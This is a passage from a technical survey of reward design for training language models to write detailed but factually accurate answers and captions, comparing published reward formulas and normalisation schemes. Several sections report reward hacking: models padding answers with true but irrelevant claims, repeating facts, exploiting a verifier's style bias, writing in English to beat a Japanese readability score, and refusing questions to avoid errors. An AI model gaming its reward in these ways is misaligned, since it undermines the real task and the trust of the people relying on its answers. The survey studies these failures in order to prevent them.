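An answer with one correct claim therefore gains from a second claim that is more likely than not to be right. Under ordinary precision, the second claim could only lower the score. The effect shrinks as answers get longer. For the long answer above, the threshold for a new claim's probability of being right is 0.73, compared with 0.75 under ordinary precision. The detail term lowers the threshold further, to 0.72 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to 0.65 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

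None of this helps with relevance. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. If such an answer contained 31 claims, all supported, the first term would be 0.97. That is higher than the long answer's 0.83 in the first row of the table, which already includes the judge's bonus. A bonus of 0.1 can therefore decide between answers with similar scores, but a model can still score higher without it by adding enough correct but irrelevant facts.

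### What each term changed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to reason at length before answering. They used about 7,000 invented questions, such as how credit card interest is calculated. They first trained the model to imitate its own most accurate answers to 3,000 of them, then trained it on the rest with GRPO. Only the final answer counted towards the claim scores.

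The table shows averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 50 means no change in quality:

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
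| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for precision learns to write short answers with little detail. The increase is even larger when measured from the end of the imitation stage, when answers averaged 17.5 supported claims. The added 1 in the denominator may have helped a little, but given the low win rate, a bigger reason is probably that the model learned to add safe statements. A general statement about immigration law is more likely to be true than a specific one about a little-known lawyer, so adding it raises precision.

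Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of supported claims again, but the win rate fell to 36.9 per cent. In the answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent while lowering precision by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. They present this version as their main model. Its reward has no detail term, since $\lambda$ is 0, but it still makes 23 per cent more supported claims than the starting model.

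With all three terms, $\lambda$ controls how much the model writes. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 added 15 supported and 6 unsupported claims per answer. About 71 per cent of the extra claims had support, close to the model's usual precision, so precision barely moved. The win rate fell below 50 per cent again, either because the extra claims were less relevant or because the judge penalised length.

In one published example, the starting model was asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The trained model made no such claim and added the hospital's address. But it also remarked that the hospital had responded to COVID-19 "like many healthcare facilities", and it gave both the address and the founding date twice. Such repetition can raise the score because VeriScore gives credit for repeated claims.

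### Imitation and DPO as baselines

The imitation stage alone raised precision to 55.9 per cent but cut supported claims by a quarter. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried following the imitation stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. For each question, they paired the two answers that differed most in precision, provided their lengths were within about 10 per cent of each other. Without that condition, the more accurate answer in a pair is usually the shorter one, and the model learns to write shorter answers.

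| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Imitation, then GRPO (main model) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO almost matched GRPO on precision, but the judge preferred its answers much less often. The GRPO reward included relevance, while the DPO pairs took no account of it, so a better comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5 per cent. By that measure, about 6 points of the 17-point gap in win rate come from the change of algorithm and the other 11 from the relevance term.

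The gains are large, but they were measured only by automatic scoring. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce them with about a tenth of the training steps, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by just 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell on both. A run this short is weak evidence of what the full training would achieve.

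The researchers counted claims that were true but did not address the question, and found that the reward rose with the number of such claims in an answer. These claims appeared in 36 per cent of the biographies written by their version of the model. They were about as common with other methods that produce long answers, so the reward may be failing to penalise padding more than causing it. In a separate comparison, removing the relevance term made no measurable difference, though this was again tested only with the shorter run.

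### Rewarding only answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fraction with an all-or-nothing score called a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

Before training, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a program picks out the eight passages most relevant to the answer, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer in one step. Not splitting the answer into separate claims makes scoring two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. A claim that no passage mentions isn't penalized, as with the neutral claims in MOCHa. The model is therefore less likely than under VeriScore to be penalized for obscure details, whether they are true or made up.

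Used alone, this reward penalizes detail more than precision does. If each claim's correctness is independent of the others', adding a claim multiplies the expected reward by the probability that the claim is correct, which can never raise it.

Only the KL penalty preserves detail. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a small $\beta$, the best policy gives almost no probability to answers with errors and leaves the relative odds of the error-free answers unchanged from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes long answers 90 per cent of the time, and a fifth of its long answers and nine tenths of its short ones are free of errors. The best policy then writes short answers a third of the time, up from a tenth, so detail declines but most answers are still long.

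Training can still go wrong in practice. In one comparison, a $\beta$ of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 did not. The formula gives practically the same best policy for both values, so the difference must come from how training proceeded. But the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001, so the safe value probably varies between models.

For Qwen3-8B, the results were as follows. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests:

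| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Imitation | 60.9 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR removed slightly more errors than the VeriScore reward, with almost none of the quality loss that VeriScore caused. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model dropped about 16 false claims per biography. It must already have encoded some information about which claims were doubtful, as InstructBLIP did about its invented objects.

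The VeriScore reward in this comparison appears to have used precision alone, without the relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also saw quality fall under that reward. The table therefore shows that Binary RAR is better than a precision-only reward, but not how it compares with their full reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested which features of the reward made the difference. Converting VeriScore to a pass or fail at 50 per cent precision still lowered the quality of answers. So did counting only contradicted claims as errors, because the model shifted towards correct but less relevant statements. When the same verifier graded answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles. The reward seems to need both a judgement of the whole answer and a strict pass mark. The strict mark also stops the model from gaining by padding, since an answer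 with thirty true facts about immigration law still fails if it makes one mistake about Leon Wildes.

### A penalty for thin answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, combined a similar all-or-nothing score with an explicit term for detail. They trained one model on both short factual questions and long answers, some with a document to work from and some without. For a long answer, the reward is

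$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for faults such as garbled text. The density penalty $p_{\text{density}}$ is 1 for an answer with no extra details, 0.5 for one with some and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one. The formula subtracts this penalty, so the reward favours detail.

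The reward favours detail only weakly. A correct answer scores 1 if it is rich and 0.8 if it is bare, so a rich answer is worth attempting only if its chance of being error-free is less than 20 percentage points below the bare answer's. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, a bare answer with five claims is error-free 77 per cent of the time. A rich answer is then the better choice only if it has ten claims or fewer.

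Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, and the answers became shorter. These are the results for Qwen3-4B. FACTS Grounding supplies a document with each question, and the other two sets do not:

| Test | Answers with no errors (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1 → 79.4 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| FActScore biographies | 5.0 → 44.2 | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact | 38.0 → 73.0 | 22.6 → 14.7 |

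Part of the gain on biographies comes from the trained model refusing to answer about 30 per cent of those questions, since an answer with no claims counts as free of errors.

Two other reward terms for detail didn't solve the problem. One gave a reward when a judge rated the answer more informative than the starting model's. It didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the starting model's longer answers contained so many errors that the judge rated the short ones higher. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. It restored length but produced the lowest accuracy of the versions compared. It counted false claims as well as true ones, so only the all-or-nothing score discouraged false claims. Once an answer contained one error, more errors didn't lower that score and still earned credit for length.

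### Writing a checklist for each question

All these terms reward the amount of detail, whether or not the question calls for it. A later paper, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a checklist for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each proposed points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each point is either required or optional. An answer earns up to 0.8 for the share of required points it covers. If it covers all of them, it can earn the remaining 0.2 from optional points.

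A checklist for Leon Wildes might require his profession, his best-known case and the dates of his career. The answer about immigration law would cover only one of the three points and score 0.27, no matter how many true facts it contained.

The full reward gives a weight of 0.5 to an all-or-nothing score for support, 0.4 to the checklist and 0.1 to a judge's preference. Wang and colleagues compared it with simpler rewards, including a version of the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues that uses the all-or-nothing score in place of precision. Some of their tests supply a document, but LongFact does not. Averaged over two judges, the LongFact results in per cent were:

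| Reward | Qwen3-4B: answers with no errors | Qwen3-4B: checklist coverage | DeepSeek 8B: answers with no errors | DeepSeek 8B: checklist coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.3 | 25.5 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| Support only | 32.8 | 26.6 | 44.2 | 13.4 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 24.6 | 29.8 | 42.7 | 14.6 |
| Support, checklist, preference | 21.9 | 32.9 | 28.2 | 21.3 |
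| Checklist only | 10.4 | 38.8 | 14.5 | 33.1 |

Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage by about 12 points for both models and made error-free answers much rarer. Rewarding support alone lowered DeepSeek's coverage and made its error-free answers more common, but it slightly raised Qwen's coverage.

The checklist has only a small advantage over a simple count here. On Qwen, it raised coverage by 3 points but lowered the share of error-free answers by nearly 3. On DeepSeek, it kept coverage close to its starting level but lost most of the improvement in accuracy. The checklist made a bigger difference when the model had a document, probably because a model can find a missing point in a document but may lack the information when answering from memory. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen's coverage was 75 per cent with the checklist and 55 per cent with the count.

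### Asking only for what the model knows

That suggests leaving anything the model doesn't know out of the checklist. If a checklist includes the year Leon Wildes opened his practice and the model doesn't know it, a recall reward teaches the model to guess. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built their checklists from the starting model's own answers, a method they call KLCF.

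For each question, the preparation goes like this:

1. The starting model writes eight varied answers.
2. A second model extracts their claims.
3. A verifier checks each claim against Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims become the checklist, after the removal of duplicates and unimportant items.

The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small model that estimates, without searching, whether a claim is true. This model is needed because the checklist doesn't cover every claim.

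During training, a checker marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $a$, $b$ and $m$ items of each kind, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \kappa\,\frac{a}{a+b+m} + \gamma\,\frac{a}{a+b} + \mu\,\bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average truthfulness score over all the answer's claims. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length. Suppose a checklist has ten items, and the answer states six correctly, gets one wrong and omits three. Its recall is 0.6 and its precision within the checklist is 0.86. If $\bar{s}$ is 0.8, the best weights that Li and colleagues found, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, give a reward of 0.76.

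They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights. The recall and precision figures are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and the win rates compare answers on LongFact with the starting model's:

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.1 | 43.5 | 51.1 | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 50.8 | 95.0 |
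| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 42.2 | 36.8 |
| Both, best weights | 68.1 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 94.6 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone caused the usual drop in recall, this time by almost half. The checklist prevented this, and the combined reward raised precision by nearly 12 points while keeping the starting model's recall. The very high win rates are less impressive than they look, because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions.

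A second experiment shows how much the checklist itself contributed. Li and colleagues started from a model that already wrote reasoned answers and compared KLCF with two rewards based on FActScore:

| Reward | F1, LongWiki | F1, LongFact | F1, Factory | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.4 | 50.7 | 17.5 | – |
| Precision | 51.0 | 50.4 | 18.4 | 29.6 |
| Precision and number of claims | 61.0 | 68.5 | 24.7 | 70.3 |
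| KLCF | 65.1 | 69.2 | 24.2 | 79.3 |

Most of the improvement in F1 came from adding any reward term for quantity. The checklist's additional effect ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 4 points. But recall in these tests is the number of supported claims divided by a constant, so it doesn't measure whether those claims were the important ones. The higher win rate suggests that the claims were somewhat better chosen.

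KLCF also scored answers faster than VeriScore, taking 2 seconds per answer compared with 11 on the same equipment, and it needed no searches. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours but only had to be done once.

Its main limitation is that the reward does nothing to teach new facts, because a fact that the starting model never mentions in eight answers can't appear on the checklist. Li and colleagues chose this design because they wanted the model to report honestly what it had already learned.

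### Deciding claim by claim

A model could also decide about each claim separately, without any estimate of what a complete answer contains. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards this directly by charging a fixed price $\epsilon$ for every claim. With $z_k$ equal to 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it is not, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon).$$

Adding a claim with a chance $p$ of being correct changes the expected reward by $p - \epsilon$, so the claim is worth making whenever $p$ is above $\epsilon$. The captioner with six possible claims, whose chances ran from 0.98 down to 0.20, would make the first four if $\epsilon$ were 0.6. Unlike a precision reward, this reward never discourages a fairly safe claim just because the other claims are safer. But it still rewards true claims that are irrelevant, so it needs some other protection against padding.

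*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) teaches models a similar skill without a reward. Its method, calibration-aware generation, uses the reasoning that current models write before they answer. A model can include doubtful facts in this reasoning, as long as it leaves them out of the answer.

Training examples were created by using VeriScore to check every step of a model's reasoning and labelling each step reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of its claims that had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything from an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 68 to 80 per cent. The model learned to write the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer by imitating these examples. Smaller models were then trained further to match a larger model's word probabilities on text the smaller models had generated.

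Luo and colleagues compared the results with their own runs of the two earlier rewards. The scores are VeriScore's F1, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware, imitation only | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Calibration-aware, with a larger model's help | 70.6 | – |

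Calibration-aware generation did best on both models, but the Binary RAR result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that Binary RAR greatly reduced false claims in that model's biographies with almost no loss of correct ones, which should clearly raise F1. In this comparison, it raised the model's F1 on biographies only from 39.9 to 40.1. The new run of Binary RAR may have worked less well than the original, in which case the table overstates the newer method's advantage.

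The labels seem to guide what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones partway through, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Removing the labels from training lowered Qwen3-14B's F1 on biographies from 54.7 to 48.1.

The trained Qwen models' answers were also 56 to 63 per cent shorter than before, which seems a lot for a method that is supposed to preserve detail. F1 could still rise because recall stops increasing once an answer contains $K$ supported claims, so cutting supported claims beyond that number does not lower the score, even if a reader would have wanted them.

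## Weights, scales and conditions for combining the goals

Every reward that combines fidelity and descriptiveness sets a threshold for how sure a model has to be before an extra claim raises its expected score. *Think Through Uncertainty* makes this threshold explicit by deducting a fixed amount for each claim. The threshold is a better guide to what the model will learn than the weights in the reward formula, which can be very misleading.

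### How sure a model has to be

Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one costs $c$ points. A claim with a chance $p$ of being correct adds $p - c(1-p)$ to the expected reward, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, a claim is worth making if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The probability of being right must exceed 0.67 with $c = 2$ and 0.9 with $c = 9$. For a given $c$, this threshold does not depend on how many claims the text already makes or how strong the model is.

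Under F1, a claim is worth making if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1, as in the radiology example. F1 is never above 1, so this threshold is never above 0.5. F1 therefore never discourages a claim that is more likely to be true than false, which is a low standard for a medical report. A common adjustment is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and a $\beta$ below 1 favours precision. The threshold becomes $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, so with $\beta = 0.5$ a claim needs a chance of more than 0.8 times the current score.

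The threshold for a weighted sum, $wP + (1-w)R$, also depends on the length of the text. If a text makes $k$ claims with an average chance $m$ of being correct, and there are $N$ relevant facts, another claim is worth making when

$$p > m\,\frac{wN}{wN + (1-w)(k+1)}.$$

An equally weighted sum of precision and recall rewards riskier guesses as captions grow. Suppose an image has 50 relevant facts and the claims so far have an average 90 per cent chance of being correct. The fifth claim then needs an 82 per cent chance of being correct to avoid lowering the expected reward, but the forty-first needs only 49 per cent. This is because one more error barely changes the precision of a long caption, while one more correct claim always adds 1/50 to recall.

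The captioner with six possible claims and eight relevant facts shows how the rules differ:

| Claims made | Chance of the newest claim | Expected F1 | Average of precision and recall | Points with $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.218 | 0.551 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.386 | 0.603 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.515 | 0.649 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.588 | 0.662 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 2.09 |
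| 6 | 0.20 | 0.604 | 0.617 | 0.69 |

F1 is highest with five claims, and the other two rewards are highest with four. After four claims, adding a fifth raises F1 if its chance of being correct is above 0.29. The threshold is 0.54 for the average of precision and recall, and 0.67 for the points system. These two rewards stop at the same place only because the fifth claim's chance is 0.5. If it were 0.6, adding the claim would raise the average but lower the expected score under the points system. With 70 per cent of the weight on precision, the captioner would stop after three claims.

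### Why equal weights can be unequal

Reinforcement learning depends on the differences between the rewards of sampled texts. A score that hardly varies from one text to the next has little influence, even with a large weight.

GRPO turns the reward of each text into an *advantage*, which determines how much training raises or lowers that text's probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

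The mean and the standard deviation come from the group of texts sampled for the same input. Suppose a group contains four captions, and the reward is precision plus recall:

| Caption | Precision | Recall | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from recall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.16 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.4 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
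| D | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The last two columns are identical. Removing precision from the reward would change nothing, even though it nominally has half the weight. Recall varies ten times as much as precision here, so precision would need ten times recall's weight to cancel it out.

This makes CCCaption's weight of 0.05 for completeness look less extreme. If correctness and completeness varied like precision and recall in this table, moving from caption A to caption B would gain 0.01 for completeness and lose 0.019 for correctness. A weight of 0.95 for correctness would therefore favour caption A, but not by a large margin.

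### Standardising each score

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed this problem for any number of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward. Their remedy is to standardise each reward separately before adding them:

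$$A_i = \sum_{l} \frac{r_{l,i} - \text{mean}(r_l)}{\text{std}(r_l)}.$$

Both correlations then become 0.71.

They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The accuracy reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model's translation (%) |
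|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and the model trained with GRPO learned to avoid them by writing in English. The same thing happened with Chinese. After GRPO, 68.7 per cent of the outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent before training and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO.

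A better readability reward also solved most of this problem. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, only 1.2 per cent of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese. A judge model preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5 per cent of the time, close to the 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. Standardising each reward separately limited the damage from a flawed reward, but helped much less once the flaw was fixed.

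After standardising, the four captions have precision advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the negatives of their recall advantages. The two advantages add up to zero for every caption, so the model learns nothing from these captions.

Something similar happened when Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with two conflicting rewards. One came from a model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers about as long as a reference. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as before training. They consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter and conflict. But standardising the rewards cannot improve both goals unless some of the sampled texts are better on both.

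Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed nearly the same formula for a different reason. They were concerned that GRPO can give the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Suppose two texts are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first text fails both. GRPO gives the texts advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second text passes one or both. GDPO doubles these to −1.41 and 1.41 when the second text passes both. It also standardises the totals over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

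This example exaggerates the problem, because in a group of only two texts GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 for *any* difference in reward, even with a single reward. In larger groups, the size of a difference affects the advantages. Two captions with the same sum, such as one with precision 0.9 and recall 0.3 and another with 0.6 for both, will still get the same advantage. This is a fault only if the sum poorly represents what the designer wanted.

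GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools correctly and in the required format. With GDPO, accuracy averaged 32.8 per cent over five runs and the format was correct 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy fell to 29.3 per cent and the model never learned the format.

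The evidence from captioning is stronger. Ye and colleagues standardised BalCapRL's precision, recall and language scores separately, and then repeated the training with ordinary GRPO on their sum:

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Scores standardised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
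| Scores summed first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Training with the same three scores and nominal weights improved the captioner in one case and made it worse than the starting model in the other. The shorter captions suggest that recall had lost most of its influence when the scores were summed.

Once the scores were on a common scale, their exact weights mattered much less. Ye and colleagues kept the weights for recall and language at 0.3 and varied the weight for precision. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8, and raising it to 0.4 added only another 1.3 points. A weight of 0.1 gave the best CapArena result, and they chose it for their main model.

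Separate standardisation does not always help, though. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO for writing programs, using seven rewards and four model sizes. The average share of problems solved differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. The paper's own method did better than both at all four sizes. It keeps the ordinary sum but divides it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. This changes how strongly a group of texts affects training, but not which text in the group gets the highest advantage, so the method would still favour caption D.

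### When a small difference is only noise

Standardising also enlarges meaningless differences. If a judge is slightly inconsistent, four equally accurate captions might get precision scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.96. After standardisation, these become −1, 1, −1 and 1, so random noise has about as much influence as a real difference between recall scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the reward's standard deviation falls to a tenth of its value, the bound becomes 100 times as large, other things being equal. The result is for a single total reward, but the same problem applies to each score when the scores are standardised separately. Precision is especially prone to it when the captioner is good, because most captions then contain few errors and their precision scores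 vary little.

One solution is to measure each score's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and use those values for every group. A group with unusually similar precision scores would then produce small precision advantages, as it should. Ichihara and colleagues tried this for translation and found no reward hacking, although the results were slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They take this as evidence that a sensible scale matters more than standardising within each group. However, the right values differ between kinds of text, and the policy's scores change during training.

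### Balances that a weighted sum cannot reach

Even on a common scale, some balances are out of reach of any weighted sum. Suppose three captioners always produce captions with these scores:

| Captioner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bold | 0.60 | 0.90 |

All three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no other option is better on one score and at least as good on the other. Which one is best depends on what the reader needs.

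With a weight $w$ on precision, the middle captioner scores $0.5 + 0.3w$. It matches or beats the cautious captioner only if $w$ is at most 0.57, and the bold captioner only if $w$ is at least 0.67, so it never has the highest score. The bold captioner wins when $w$ is below 0.63, and the cautious one wins when $w$ is above it. Someone tuning the weight would see captions jump from one extreme to the other and might conclude that nothing in between exists.

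This happens because the middle captioner lies below the straight line between the other two. Using the cautious captioner for 57 per cent of images and the bold one for the rest would give an average precision of 0.80 and an average recall of 0.56, compared with the middle captioner's recall of 0.50. If only averages matter, the weighted sum therefore gives the right result by excluding the middle captioner.

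But an average can hide differences between captions that matter to a reader. In that mixture, 43 per cent of the captions would have a precision of only 0.60, and the reader would not know which ones. Someone who depends on a single caption may well prefer that every caption have a precision of 0.80. A reward can reflect that preference only if it applies a standard to each text separately.

### Rewarding detail only after accuracy

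A simple way to apply such a standard is a *gate*, which counts recall only if precision reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the middle captioner scores highest at 0.50, while the cautious one scores 0.30 and the bold one scores 0.

Liu and colleagues tested gates on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was much easier than solving the problems, and the models learned to do it first, while correctness fell. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of answers exceeded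 the limit.

The same reasoning applies to descriptions. Getting claims right is harder than adding them, so it makes sense to let the reward for detail depend on accuracy, rather than the other way round.

Mao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CineCap*, used a gate to train a model to describe how a video was filmed, including its camera movements, shot sizes and composition. A judge splits the generated caption and a human-checked reference into claims and counts the matches. Precision and recall each have a weight of 0.5. In early tests, precision dominated and the model wrote shorter, more conservative captions, so Mao and colleagues added a third term with a weight of 0.1:

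$$r_{\text{cov}} = \begin{cases} -\min\!\left(1,\; \dfrac{|n_{\text{ref}} - n|}{n_{\text{ref}}}\right) & \text{if precision} > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims in the caption and $n_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the reference. The term pushes the captioner towards making as many claims as the reference, but only once most of its claims are correct. Because precision here means agreement with the reference, a true detail that the reference omits counts as an error.

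They compared several versions after first training Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate 80,000 examples:

| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 71.1 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Precision and recall | 74.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| With a length penalty | 70.2 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| With the claim-count term, no gate | 74.0 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| With the claim-count term and gate | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

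Most of the improvement came from rewarding precision and recall. The gated term added only 0.6 points to F1, which is weak evidence for gates in general. There is clearer evidence that counting claims worked better than controlling length, which raised recall but eliminated the gain in precision.

The formula also has a flaw. The third term is never positive, so a caption that passes the gate can get a penalty that a less accurate caption avoids. Suppose the reference makes 20 claims and the caption makes 12, of which nine match. The caption's precision is exactly 0.75, so the gate stays closed and the reward is 0.600. Deleting one of the false claims raises precision to 0.82 and opens the gate. The caption now makes nine fewer claims than the reference, and the penalty for this lowers its reward to 0.589, slightly less than it would get by keeping the false claim.

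Turning the penalty into a bonus would fix this. If the term stayed at 0 below the gate and, above it, equaled 1 minus the relative difference in claims, passing the gate could never lower the reward. In the example, deleting the false claim would raise the reward from 0.600 to 0.689.

Any gate also makes the reward jump at its threshold, so a judge's small mistake near that point can decide whether a caption gets all the credit for its detail or none. If a weak captioner almost never passes, the gated term gives it almost no signal, so the threshold has to be reachable from the start. Mao and colleagues reduced both risks by leaving the main recall reward outside the gate.

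Most of the effect of BalCapRL's gate on caption length comes from its lower limit, which is half the length of the reference. When Ye and colleagues set only an upper limit, at three times the reference length, captions were about as short as with no gate. Adding the lower limit raised the average length from 80 words to 313 and DCScore from 39.4 to 54.0. But captions that long did badly in whole-caption comparisons, with a CapArena score of −62.7 versus −19.0 when the upper limit was twice the reference length.

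### Setting a target for average accuracy

A constraint is a gentler version of a gate. The designer chooses a minimum average precision $t$, and training makes recall as high as possible without going below it. The usual way to do this is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[P] - t\big)$$

while adjusting $\lambda$. If average precision is below the target, $\lambda$ rises and errors become more expensive. If precision is above the target, $\lambda$ falls and the captioner has more freedom to add detail.

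The advantage of a constraint on precision is that people can understand the target. "At least 95 per cent of claims should be correct" is much easier to discuss with a hospital than a weight of 0.7, whose effect depends on how much each score varies. Rescaling precision also doesn't matter, because $\lambda$ adapts to it.

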